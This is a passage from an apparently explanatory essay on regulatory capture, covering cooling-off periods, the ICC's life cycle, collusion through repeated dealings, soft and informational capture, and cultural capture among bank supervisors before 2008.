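Finally, toughness helps a regulator get hired only if the employer values the skill it demonstrates. Firms that specialize in SEC cases can judge the SEC lawyers they face and use the same skill for their clients. Refusing a patent application shows much less about an examiner's skill. Even for some SEC lawyers, contacts may matter more than skill. deHaan and colleagues found weaker results on some measures for lawyers based in Washington, near senior officials, and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.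 These explanations fit the evidence, but no study has compared them directly.

### What cooling-off periods do

A cooling-off period restricts what former officials can do for some time after they leave government. In the United States, these rules mostly limit whom former officials may contact, not where they may work. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* describes a lifetime ban on representing a private party in a specific matter they worked on in government, and a two-year ban covering a broader range of issues. Senior officials also face a one-year ban, but they can still advise clients behind the scenes during that year.

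Officials care about these limits, because they give up pay to avoid them. In payroll data on 22 million federal employees, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that salaries in 33 agencies clustered just below the threshold for the one-year ban. They estimate that 49% of regulators in those agencies respond to the threshold, giving up an average of $6,400 each. The clustering appeared at the SEC only after its exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behavior among congressional staff, who kept their salaries below the level that would have barred them from lobbying their former employers for a year.

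This makes the rules easier to escape than they look. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. They estimate that abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, not from observed changes to the ban, and they apply to a mild restriction. An outright ban on industry jobs could reduce recruitment much more.

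A ban on regulators taking industry jobs poses the greatest risk to agencies that lose staff quickly. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. If a ban deterred such people from joining, the agency would have to pay more or accept less capable staff, who would uncover less information that a regulator could hide on a firm's behalf.

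De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that the length of a cooling-off period should depend on the official's report and that a single length for every agency is unlikely to be best. The careers of S&P 500 leaders also suggest that one rule would affect agencies very differently. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, more than a third of the former officials among these leaders took their company jobs within two years of leaving government, and the gap was much shorter for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve than for those from the SEC.

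## Do agencies become more captured as they age?

Political scientists have long suspected that dealing with the same industry for many years weakens an agency, even as individual officials come and go. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) gave this idea its best-known form, a life cycle in four stages. During gestation, people harmed by an industry campaign until Congress passes a law. In its youth, the agency is keen but inexperienced, and the industry fights it in court. In maturity, the public has lost interest, and the agency settles into a routine and avoids conflict with the firms it deals with every day. In old age, it mostly protects those firms' existing position, often until a scandal or an emergency revives public attention.

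### The railroads' commission

This theory is based largely on the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, divides that history at the end of the First World War. Farmers and commercial shippers had demanded the commission because railroads charged them exorbitant and discriminatory rates, and these groups were its main supporters for about 30 years. The railroads and the courts hampered the commission for its first two decades. The Hepburn Act of 1906 then let it set maximum rates, and its power and prestige were greatest in the following ten years.

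The commission lost support from shippers, who became less active once it had ended the worst discrimination, and from farmers, who lost political influence as people moved to the cities. Meanwhile, the railroads had accepted regulation, and the commission needed their cooperation to carry out its growing duties. In 1920 Congress told it to set rates that would give the railroad industry as a whole a fair return. From then on, Huntington argues, it looked to the railroads for political support.

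In 1950 the president sent Congress almost identical plans to reorganize the ICC and five other commissions under stronger chairmen. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings. The Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13 but let four of the other five stand.

The trucking law of 1935 is the best evidence of what the railroads received in return. The commission acknowledged in 1932 that almost nobody wanted it to protect shippers from high trucking rates. The demand for regulation came mainly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates imposed on their competitors. The commission endorsed regulation anyway, and railroad representatives helped draft the bill. Most truckers opposed it at first, as did all the main farm organizations. This history is much stronger evidence than Olney's letter, because it shows an industry working for a rule that would hurt its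 rivals. But the commissioners may have believed that price wars were ruining the transport system.

The railroads defended the commission's independence and asked Congress to enlarge its powers. This support rewarded the commission as an organization rather than individual officials, as a job offer or a dinner would.

*Marasmus* is a medical term for wasting away, and Huntington thought it had set in because the commission stayed loyal to the railroads while trucks and aircraft took their traffic. Railroad support had kept the agency strong for two decades and became a weakness only when the railroads' own influence declined.

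### How repeated dealings can replace a contract

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the product of repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. No court will enforce a firm's promise of a favor to a regulator, so the firm keeps its promise because it expects to deal with the agency again. How collusion develops and where it ends up depend on how patient the principal, the regulator and the firm are and on what each knows.

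We can use the earlier figures to see why patience matters. Suppose the firm takes on a new project every year, and the agency finds proof of efficiency in one year out of four. Hiding the proof saves the firm $317,000. Congress offers the agency $100,000 for an honest report. To make up for that lost reward, the firm must spend $125,000 on a favor, because a fifth of what it spends is wasted. The agency keeps quiet first, and the firm is supposed to deliver the favor afterward. If the firm doesn't, the agency never trusts it again.

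By cheating, the firm keeps $125,000 now. By keeping its word, it preserves a relationship that will earn it $192,000 in one year out of four, or $48,000 a year on average. Let δ be the weight it puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. The promise is credible if

125,000 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 48,000

which requires δ to be at least about 0.72. A firm that values next year's dollar at 90 cents will keep its word, but one that expects to leave the industry soon won't. The threshold also depends on how often the agency has something to hide. If that happened only one year in ten, δ would have to be at least 0.87.

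More generally, if the firm's stake is S and the agency has proof to hide with probability x each year, the most expensive favor the firm can credibly promise costs

F = δxS/(1 − δ + δx)

Congress has to pay the agency only slightly more than this favor is worth to the agency. The last column of the table shows the transfer cost that would produce the same reward if a court enforced the deal.

| Firm's weight on next year (δ) | Largest credible favor | Reward Congress must pay | Equivalent transfer cost |
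|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $31,000 | $25,000 | 11.9 |
| 0.6 | $86,000 | $69,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | $219,000 | $176,000 | 0.8 |
| Close to 1 | $317,000 | $254,000 | 0.25 |

Laffont and Tirole assumed a transfer cost and attributed it to the waste in favors. In this example, most of the cost arises because promises are hard to trust, and only a completely patient firm faces a cost as low as 0.25, the amount due to waste alone. Martimort likewise derives the cost of side contracts from repeated dealings and links it to the design of regulatory institutions. A legislature can therefore raise the cost of collusion through rules unrelated to bribery, such as those on how long officials serve.

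### Why would collusion grow with time?

Nothing in the example so far makes an old agency more captured than a new one. If the firm is patient enough, the deal works as well in the first year as in the fiftieth. For capture to increase with age, something must change over time, most likely what the two sides know about each other.

Suppose a new agency doesn't trust the firm at all. Congress can ignore the danger of capture, so it asks an inefficient firm for an effort of 0.885 and pays the agency a flat salary. Some years later, the agency thinks the firm has a 50% chance of keeping its word. A dollar the firm spends on favors is now worth 40 cents to the agency, after allowing for waste. Congress does best to lower the effort to 0.838 and offer the agency a reward of $118,000 for proof that the firm is efficient. When trust is complete, the effort falls to 0.792 and the reward rises to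 $217,000. The firm's incentives weaken over the decades because Congress is responding sensibly to a closer relationship between the agency and the firm, though an observer might blame bureaucratic habit.

These figures assume that Congress looks only one year ahead. A more patient legislature might pay more at the start to keep trust from forming, while one that expects to lose the next election would leave the problem to its successors.

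This explanation is incomplete, though. If Congress always sets the reward high enough, the firm never delivers a favor, so the agency never learns whether the firm keeps its word. Trust has to grow in some other way, perhaps through small courtesies that Congress doesn't bother to prevent, or in periods when Congress has set the reward too low.

### Friendly at birth, revived in middle age

Some agencies probably never opposed their industries, as the life cycle theory says they do at first. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, kept new trunk airlines out from the start. Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013) makes a similar claim about the ICC, saying that the railroads secured the appointment of its first chairman, a lawyer with long experience of their industry. But Huntington counts that chairman, Judge Thomas Cooley, among the prominent appointees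 who enhanced the commission's reputation. A chairman's background is weak evidence either way. The railroads spent much of the next 20 years fighting the commission in court, which suggests that they hadn't captured it.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, compares the life-cycle theory with two rivals, including the view, which he associates with Stigler, that industries design agencies as cartel managers from the beginning. He points out that finding an agency friendly to its industry at one moment can't show which of these two theories is right, because both predict it. A researcher has to follow the agency through its whole life to tell them apart.

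The other rival is Weingast's own theory of political cycles. Legislators serve a large, unorganized group, such as consumers, as long as its members vote on the issue. When those voters lose interest, only the industry still rewards legislators, so policy shifts toward it. This resembles Bernstein's account, except that the shift can reverse. If voters begin to care again, Congress will turn a captured agency back toward the public, whatever the agency's age.

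Weingast tested the three theories on agency budgets. He reasoned that serving unorganized people costs an agency more than serving an organized industry, so the size of its budget should indicate whom Congress wants it to serve. The theory of political cycles fit best in four of his five cases: consumer products, workplace safety, nuclear power and the Federal Trade Commission. None of the theories explained the fifth case, the Food and Drug Administration.

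Weingast concluded that the results, though tentative, ruled out the life cycle. That conclusion is too strong for some of his cases. His budget figures cover three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the workplace safety agency, and both agencies were new. Such short records can't rule out a decline that might take decades. The Federal Trade Commission is a better test because it was already 50 years old when his figures for it began.

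### What deregulation did to the theory

The end of the ICC fits the life cycle only loosely. Huntington saw the agency wasting away in 1952, but according to Stone and Landry's *Sunsetting the ICC*, by the mid-1970s it had become the premier independent agency in the federal government and regulated every form of domestic transport except aviation. It started to shrink only after that. It closed at the end of 1995, and its successor regulates only railroads, less strictly than the ICC had. American Heritage judged that the commission had lasted several decades longer than the railroad monopoly it was created to manage.

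Truckers' loss of protection contradicts the idea that old agencies simply protect their industries. The end of controls was partly a victory for the railroads, which had supported the Interstate Commerce Commission longest and stood to gain from deregulation. Neither outcome depended much on the commission's age.

Deregulation also left fewer of the single-industry agencies Bernstein described. Moss and Carpenter note that such agencies have become far less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. An agency that oversees thousands of firms in many industries deals with each firm less often. In the repeated-dealings example, less frequent dealings make a promise harder to trust.

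### Aging or a change of government?

The ICC's turn toward the railroads shows how hard it is to identify an effect of age. The commission was 33 years old in 1920, but farmers were also losing influence and Congress had just rewritten the commission's mandate. Huntington also cites the arrival of Presidents Harding and Coolidge, who had little interest in strict regulation, but Harding can't explain the 1920 law because he took office a year after it passed.

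A better test would compare old and young agencies under the same government. If a new president makes them all more lenient at once, the cause is political. If each agency grows more lenient over the decades, under presidents of both parties and without a new statute, aging is a more plausible cause. The comparison could still mislead, because industries may help friendly agencies survive and press Congress to abolish hostile ones. The oldest agencies would then be the friendliest even if none of them had changed.

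The most direct evidence would come from comparing firms supervised by one agency in a single year. If trust drives capture, officials should overlook more problems at firms they have supervised for longer. Leniency alone wouldn't prove this, because a firm with a long clean record deserves fewer inspections. Researchers would need a second inspector, new to the firm, to check what the first one had missed. This method would work even for agencies too young to compare across decades, such as the government institutes that test advanced AI models.

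### Rotation, fixed terms and sunset reviews

Rotating staff directly disrupts the relationship between a firm and its regulator. Suppose a firm with a δ of 0.9 faces a one-in-three chance each year that its regulator will be replaced by someone who knows nothing of past favors. Its effective δ falls to 0.6, and the deal collapses because the firm needs a δ of at least 0.72 when the reward is $100,000.

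The drawback of rotation is that new staff know less and find proof less often. In the example, Congress still saves money on rents and rewards as long as rotated staff succeed in at least 26% of their investigations, compared with 50% for experienced staff. But this threshold doesn't account for Congress using the weak contract more often for firms that really are inefficient when the agency finds proof less often.

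Rotation also can't stop a deal that successors can observe, such as the public hiring in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

*Corporations and Regulators* (2013) recommends nearly the opposite policy, lifelong careers in an independent, research-oriented agency. Officials who expect to stay have less reason to please a future employer. But they also have longer to build relationships with the firms, so a policy that reduces the revolving-door problem can worsen the one Martimort studied. An agency might avoid part of this conflict by keeping its staff for life but rotating them among the firms they oversee. It would lose their knowledge of particular firms but not of the industry.

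In theory, a fixed, nonrenewable term has an advantage over random rotation. In an official's last year, the firm has no reason to deliver a favor because it has no future dealings to protect. The official expects this and reports honestly. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, so the deal never begins. The argument fails if the official's successor takes over the relationship or if the firm offers the official a job afterward.

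The right term length depends on more than capture. *Regulatory Inertia* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2003) finds that independence from politicians gives regulators and interest groups more room to collude, but also makes it harder for each new government to shift policy toward its own preferences. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* compares regulators who lose office whenever the government changes with regulators who stay. A regulator who leaves with the government can't promise a firm leniency under the next one, but the firm also can't count on stable rules. In *The ICC Re-examined*, Huntington defended a proposal to end the ICC's independence by moving its regulatory work into the Department of Commerce, under the general policy guidance of the department's secretary.

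A sunset law closes an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This could break up an old relationship between the agency and the industry, or at least force the agency to justify itself to people outside the industry. But skilled staff may leave as the date approaches, and those who remain have to spend time defending the agency instead of investigating firms. Each review also gives the industry a chance to reward or punish the agency. If the Senate hearings of 1950 are any guide, the firms that benefit most from an agency will be the best represented when legislators decide whether to keep it.

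## Can reliance on industry information capture an agency without payment?

In every model so far, the industry offers officials something they want, such as a job, a favor or political support. But an industry also knows more than its regulator, and it can share that knowledge for free. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) tries to explain why many rulings by Western agencies clearly favor the firms they regulate, even though most officials spend their careers in public service and outright bribery is rare. Agrell and Gautier attribute this to **soft capture**, in which an agency passes on the firm's own information because doing so is cheaper than investigating, and the firm pays nothing.

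### A free study and a costly one

As in Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm knows its costs, Congress doesn't, and the agency's job is to find out. But here the agency has only soft information. Its report is right with some probability, and Congress can see that it has received a report but not how accurate the report is. Congress pays m for a report. The agency can spend m on its own study, which has accuracy µR, or hand in the firm's study, which has a lower accuracy, µF, and costs the agency nothing. If it hands in the firm's study, it keeps the money.

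Suppose a firm is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient, and a unit of its product costs it $4 million to make if it is efficient and $5 million if it isn't. The value of an extra unit to the public starts at $10 million and falls by $1 million with each unit. The agency's study costs $100,000 and is right 80% of the time, while the firm's is right 70% of the time.

An efficient firm that claims high costs gains $1 million on every unit Congress orders at the higher price. Congress therefore orders less from a firm that claims high costs when it suspects the claim is false. Its best order, q, satisfies

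S′(q) = θ + [ν/(1 − ν)]·Δθ

Here S′(q) is the value of an extra unit, θ is the inefficient firm's unit cost, Δθ is the cost gap, and ν is the probability that the firm is efficient, given the report. With no report, Congress orders 4 units. If an 80% accurate report finds the firm efficient, the odds that it is efficient are four to one, and the order falls to 1 unit. If the report finds it inefficient, the order rises to 4.75 units. The agency's study correctly identifies an efficient firm 80% of the time, so that firm's average rent is $1.75 million. The firm's own study identifies it as efficient less often, so its rent is higher.

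| What happens (millions of dollars) | Efficient firm's average rent | Public's average gain after paying the agency |
|---|---|---|
| There is no agency | 4.00 | 13.00 |
| The agency does its own study and receives only its cost | 1.75 | 13.46 |
| The agency passes on the firm's study and Congress doesn't realize | 2.13 | 12.88 |
| The agency passes on the firm's study and Congress allows for it | 3.24 | 13.09 |
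| Congress pays enough to make the agency do its own study | 1.75 | 12.76 |

If Congress mistakes the firm's study for the agency's, the public is worse off than with no agency. If Congress realizes what is happening, it reacts less strongly to each report, which is better for the public but raises the efficient firm's rent further.

The agency and the firm both gain without making an agreement, so neither has to trust the other, and there is no promise for a court to enforce or an investigator to uncover. A cooling-off period wouldn't prevent this kind of capture.

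The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because a real firm could also slant its study toward high costs. Agrell and Gautier call the firm's information biased, but in their mathematics it is only noisy, equally likely to err in either direction. An efficient firm gains because errors hide its efficiency, while an inefficient firm earns no rent whatever the study finds.

### Why Congress might tolerate it

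To get the better study, Congress has to reward accuracy instead of mere delivery. It can do this because the contract the firm chooses later reveals its true costs. But the firm's free study would also earn the reward 70% of the time. The agency's own study raises the chance by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least

m/(µR − µF) = $1 million

to cover a cost of $100,000. Congress would pay it 80% of the time, or $800,000 on average, for a study worth only about $370,000 more than the firm's. It does better to accept the firm's study.

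An efficient firm would also now have reason to pay the agency not to investigate, as in the standard model. If a fifth of what the firm spends on favors is wasted, the bonus must rise to $2.5 million.

Agrell and Gautier conclude that toleration is best when the firm's information is fairly accurate and not much worse than what the agency could produce. If the firm's information is poor and the agency's isn't much better, Congress should do without the agency.

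Congress still pays the agency for a report that costs nothing to produce, because the firm supplies its study only to keep the agency from doing a better one. Any informative report lowers the firm's rent, so the firm would send nothing if the agency couldn't afford to investigate. An agency's expertise is therefore useful even if the agency never uses it, and a more capable agency will tend to receive more accurate studies from the firm.

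### Safety standards and network codes

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is Agrell and Gautier's most extreme example. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered grew from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. In practice it relies on "national consensus standards" that trade and professional associations write. For its 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, it relied on industry consultants, who estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. Firms actually spent $228 million to $278 million. A 1995 congressional report found similar overestimates for rules on lead, cotton dust and formaldehyde.

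These figures show that the industry's information was inaccurate, but they don't show that it weakened the rules. OSHA regulated vinyl chloride despite the estimate. Firms may also overestimate a cost in good faith, because they haven't yet had to look for a cheaper method. The errors seem to have shrunk over time. OSHA moved resources from technical analysis to site inspections, but Agrell and Gautier suggest that it kept just enough analysts to make an independent study a credible threat.

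A common code for connecting Europe's electricity transmission grids was among the tasks of ACER, a new European energy regulator due to start work in March 2011. But the grid operators' own body, ENTSO-E, had started in July 2009 and in practice wrote the code. National regulators could do little to check such work, since some oversaw as many as 800 firms.

Sweden's experience suggests that an industry's proposal can shape the rules a regulator later writes. In 2001 the government asked the energy regulator for rules on the quality of electricity supply. The regulator instead endorsed a voluntary scheme from the industry's association, under which companies compensated customers for power cuts. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and payments in the industry's scheme. This may be because the scheme was sensible, but nobody can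 tell without knowing what the regulator would have proposed without it.

### Too much information

Agencies can also have more information than they can use. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how letters, meetings, technical comments and petitions can overwhelm officials who are writing a rule. American law requires an agency to consider everything it receives. A company may send an agency as much as it likes, whereas appeals courts limit the length of a brief. The company doesn't pay for the time officials spend reading what it sends, and it may sue if they miss something.

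The volume of industry information also drives out opponents. A public interest group has to pay experts to read the record, and the more technical the dispute becomes, the harder it is to explain to donors why it matters. As the cost rises and the likely benefit falls, the group drops out, sometimes midway through the rulemaking. Officials then face comments and lawsuits mainly from industry. Even officials committed to the agency's mission may be relieved to let the industry write the rule because that gets it finished sooner.

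Unlike a bribe, industry information can influence officials who are determined to resist. This influence can also be unintended, since a careful lawyer has good reason to put every argument on the record. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, unintended influence isn't capture, though the lack of intent doesn't make the public any better off. Wagner's account fits the evidence on the Dodd-Frank rules, where expertise seemed to matter more than campaign donations.

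### Complex industries

The agency in Agrell and Gautier's model can always produce its own study if it spends enough, which may be unrealistic in some industries. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. A tougher agency doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that expects its work to be used against it invests less in regulating itself, which leaves the agency with less to learn from.

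Governments can respond by making the agency more capable or the industry simpler. McCarty's chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) describes this choice after the 2008 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks or separate commercial from investment banking, while opponents of intervention thought this would be futile or harmful. The Dodd-Frank Act mostly took a middle course by strengthening the agencies and leaving the structure of the industry alone. If complexity itself favors the industry, the agencies then have to keep improving as the products they oversee become more complicated.

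### Who knows what, and how much freedom to give

Lefebvre and Martimort (2022), in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, ask how much discretion Congress should give an agency when interest groups may or may not know what the agency knows. Without any groups, Congress should give the agency less freedom the more their aims differ. Suppose the level of some activity that Congress would want to permit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the agency always wants to permit 2 more. Congress should then let the agency choose any level up to 8, or up to 7 if the agency wants 3 more.

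An interest group that wants high levels gains only partly from pulling the agency toward its own view, because the agency will choose higher levels when it is free to, but Congress will lower the cap. Lefebvre and Martimort add that the scope for capture depends on whether the group shares the agency's information. When groups can decide whether to become informed, those whose aims are close to Congress's do so, while more extreme groups stay poorly informed. Under a broad range of conditions, this lets Congress give the agency more discretion. The result is less reassuring about regulated firms than about campaigning organizations, since a firm knows its own technology however extreme its aims are.

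Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, argues that Congress shouldn't try to remove all influence, because producing information is expensive and an industry will pay for it only if doing so can change the result. In Tai's model, the best official starts out more opposed to the industry than the public is, but can be moved by activities that also produce information. For example, if industry influence usually weakens a rule by 3 points and the public's ideal is 10, the official should start out favoring 13.

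In a companion article, *Harnessing Industry Influence*, Tai finds support in a few cases, including the Commodity Futures Trading Commission under Gary Gensler and a 1984 hazardous waste law. The law's "hammer" provisions were strict default rules that would take effect if the regulator missed a deadline. In each case, a tougher starting point led the industry to share more information and resulted in a final policy further from what the industry wanted. These cases illustrate the idea but are too few to test it. Tai also acknowledges that an industry strong enough to influence an agency may be able to block the appointment of a hostile official.

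Tai and McCarty seem to disagree about whether a hostile regulator learns more or less from a firm, but both can be right. A firm facing a harsh rule will pay for a study that might soften it, but has little reason to produce knowledge that would justify a harsher one. Tai's strategy should therefore work better for discovering that a rule costs too much than for discovering a danger.

### When the firm can refuse to be inspected

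An agency that competently does its own tests may still need the firm's permission to run them, as is usual for the government institutes that test AI models. Such an agency may soften its findings so that the firm will give it access again.

The officials don't have to want anything for themselves. Suppose a frank report prevents $10 million of harm a year. A soft report, which leaves the worst findings for a private conversation, prevents $6 million. If the agency values next year's results at 90% of this year's, a policy of soft reports is worth $60 million over the long run. A policy of frank reports is worth

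10/[1 − 0.9(1 − r)]

million dollars, where r is the chance that a frank report leads the firm to refuse all later inspections. If r is 10%, this comes to about $53 million. An agency that cares only about the public will therefore soften its reports if r is above roughly 7%.

The firm's power to refuse access has influenced the agency's findings, but given that power, the public is better off with soft reports. An agency that needs access to survive may soften its reports even when frank ones would serve the public better. If soft reports prevented only $1 million of harm a year, they would be worth $10 million in the long run, while frank reports would be worth about $18 million even if r were 50%. But an agency with nothing left to inspect could lose its budget, so its leaders might still choose soft reports.

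Refusing access can hurt the firm too, because outsiders may conclude that it has something to hide. The risk of capture is greater if the firm can reduce access quietly, for example by allowing fewer days for inspection or withholding its newest product. Firms with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, so the agency may inspect mainly the safest ones.

### Telling capture from sensible reliance

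Heavy use of industry data is not enough to show that an agency is failing the public, since it can be best for Congress to tolerate reliance on the firm's information. Errors in that information are better evidence. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, or at least resemble those in independent experts' estimates from the same time. If the industry's cost estimates are consistently higher than the independent ones, and later experience supports the independent ones, the agency has been relying on slanted information. It also matters whether the agency ever checked the industry's estimates and whether it adjusted later ones after finding the first too high.

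A stronger test would compare an agency that receives money for more analysts with a similar one that doesn't. If the first agency starts doing its own studies and its decisions move away from what firms want, reliance on industry information had probably distorted its earlier decisions. If its decisions stay the same, relying on industry information was a sensible way to save money. For an agency that needs permission to inspect, researchers could compare its internal drafts with its published reports and check whether they differ more when the agency is about to ask for access again.

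### Capacity, compulsory access and rival experts

In-house expertise makes the firm's free information more accurate and can also make an independent study worth paying for. In the earlier example, suppose better staff raised the accuracy of the agency's study to 90% but doubled its cost. If the firm couldn't pay the agency to stay idle, Congress would now do better to offer the bonus than to tolerate the firm's study, because the two studies would differ more clearly in accuracy. Extra staff would not have this effect if their work were no more accurate than the firm's.

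A firm cannot refuse an inspection that is required by law, so a frank report no longer puts future access at risk. But the firm's records may still be hard to understand, and McCarty's model suggests that a firm may respond by learning less about its own risks. A law could instead impose a strict default rule, similar to Tai's hammer, on any firm that declines an inspection. This would give the firm a reason to let inspectors in, but legislators would have to write the rule without the information the inspection was meant to provide.

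Rival experts can expose a slanted study for less than it would cost the agency to repeat it. Wagner proposes science panels, appointed advocates for groups that can't afford to take part, and competition among the dominant companies. Competition helps when one company would gain from showing that another's product is dangerous or that a safer process is affordable, but much less when every company wants the regulator to overestimate the same cost. Wagner would also have courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part in making a rule, which would give officials a reason to keep the industry's opponents involved.

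## Can shared background and social ties capture a regulator?

In Agrell and Gautier's model, officials pass along the firm's study because it saves them money. Officials may also accept an industry's claims because they identify with the people who make them, admire their status or have social ties to them. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this **cultural capture**. Regulators who take on the industry's outlook this way can sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

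### Identity, status and relationships

People tend to trust members of their own group, even in randomly assigned groups. In one experiment that Kwak cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Similarly, a bank examiner who studied and worked with bankers may think of them as "us" and of consumer advocates as "them." If she receives equally good studies from a bank and a consumer group, she may trust only the bank's, so more information won't necessarily help her.

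Status can also influence a regulator, because people imitate those they look up to, partly to gain some of the same prestige. Before the 2008 crisis, bankers were rich and glamorous, and Nobel-winning economists supported their view of markets. At the peak, banks and other financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. An official could feel sophisticated by adopting the bankers' theories, so banks didn't have to offer her anything in return.

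Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially people they will see again. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers whose productivity depended on that of colleagues who could watch them from behind, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. An examiner may likewise soften a finding that would embarrass someone she meets every week. She may do this even if she knows the finding is right and doesn't want to work for the bank, so neither a lack of information nor the hope of a job would explain it.

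Kwak expects these influences to be strongest when an issue is technical and experts disagree. Officials who can't judge an argument on its merits will give more weight to who is making it.

### Bank supervisors before 2008

In the two decades before the crisis, American financial regulators repeatedly sided with banks on disputed questions. While a Californian was suing Citibank over late fees on her credit card, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under that classification, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, applied to the fees. Twenty-five states backed the customer and fifteen backed the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The Federal Reserve also declined to enforce consumer protection laws against mortgage lenders that belonged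 to banking groups but were not themselves banks.

The supervisors mostly believed that competition would protect consumers and that free markets would make credit cheaper. Until 2010, no federal agency had protecting consumers of financial products as its main task, so few people became bank regulators for that reason. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank by staff of the new consumer bureau. An employee of the bank's regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, taking him for one of the visitors.

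Critics of deregulation found it hard to change policy. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. The Federal Reserve's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticized him strongly, and policy stayed the same.

Cultural capture is only one possible explanation for this. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who had favored deregulation long before they came to Washington. Bankers and their supervisors also knew each other socially in earlier decades, when regulation was stricter. Kwak responds that status and trust became more influential because finance grew more complicated and bankers' pay pulled further ahead of officials'. This is plausible, but Kwak doesn't test it.

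### Inside the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, investigated its own failures in 2009. Its president, William Dudley, formerly of Goldman Sachs, asked the finance professor David Beim to interview staff for a confidential report. According to ProPublica, Beim found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses, that managers weakened findings to reach consensus, and that many staff thought supervisors deferred too much to banks. One supervisor told him of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

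Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of the expert examiners it hired after the financial crisis, and was stationed at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. Some were about a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold shares in its Brazilian business for a few years, which made Santander's capital look stronger. Michael Silva, Segarra's superior at the New York Fed, called the deal "legal but shady." After the team questioned Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, even though the law requires banks to answer the New York Fed's questions.

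Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Silva spent much of a 40-minute meeting urging her to change this conclusion, and fired her a week later. The New York Fed says it dismissed her only for poor performance, and Goldman says it has long dealt with conflicts comprehensively. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without ruling on whether her claims were true.

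The recordings are better evidence of a timid organization than of officials who had adopted Goldman's outlook. Silva disliked the Santander deal and was still angry that Goldman had hesitated to help rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008. He backed down partly because the New York Fed's chief lawyer told him he had no power to block the deal. An agency where staff fear their bosses and every finding requires consensus will produce weak findings even if its staff don't share the bankers' outlook.

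### Measuring identification and connections

*I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) analyzes 254 responses to a survey of supervisors at the two Dutch financial regulators. The survey measured how much they identified with the financial sector by asking, for example, whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. The average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most supervisors didn't identify strongly with the sector. Supervisors who had worked in the sector longer identified with it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.17).

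Among supervisors equally attached to their profession, those who identified more with the financial sector did their jobs slightly worse (a standardized coefficient of −0.17). The simple correlation was only −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better performance. The harm was largest among supervisors with a weak professional identity (roughly −0.37) and almost disappeared among those with a strong one.

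The measure of performance is a serious weakness. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on items such as whether they completed their assigned duties. These ratings don't measure leniency, and a supervisor sympathetic to the industry might get excellent ones in an agency that had adopted the industry's outlook.

Veltrop and de Haan doubt that rotating staff would help, because they see no sign that identification with the industry depends on how long someone has been a supervisor. But their regression shows slightly stronger identification among longer-serving supervisors (0.14). This is weak support for rotation, since the survey didn't follow anyone over time.

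Data on banks' capital come closer to measuring leniency. A bank that takes more risk keeps the profits if it succeeds, while deposit insurance covers part of the losses if it fails. Supervisors can offset this advantage by making riskier banks hold more capital. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2016), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, studied 448 American banking groups between 2001 and 2013. In 157 of them, at least one director had worked for or advised a regulator. For the same increase in risk, these groups raised their capital less than the others did.

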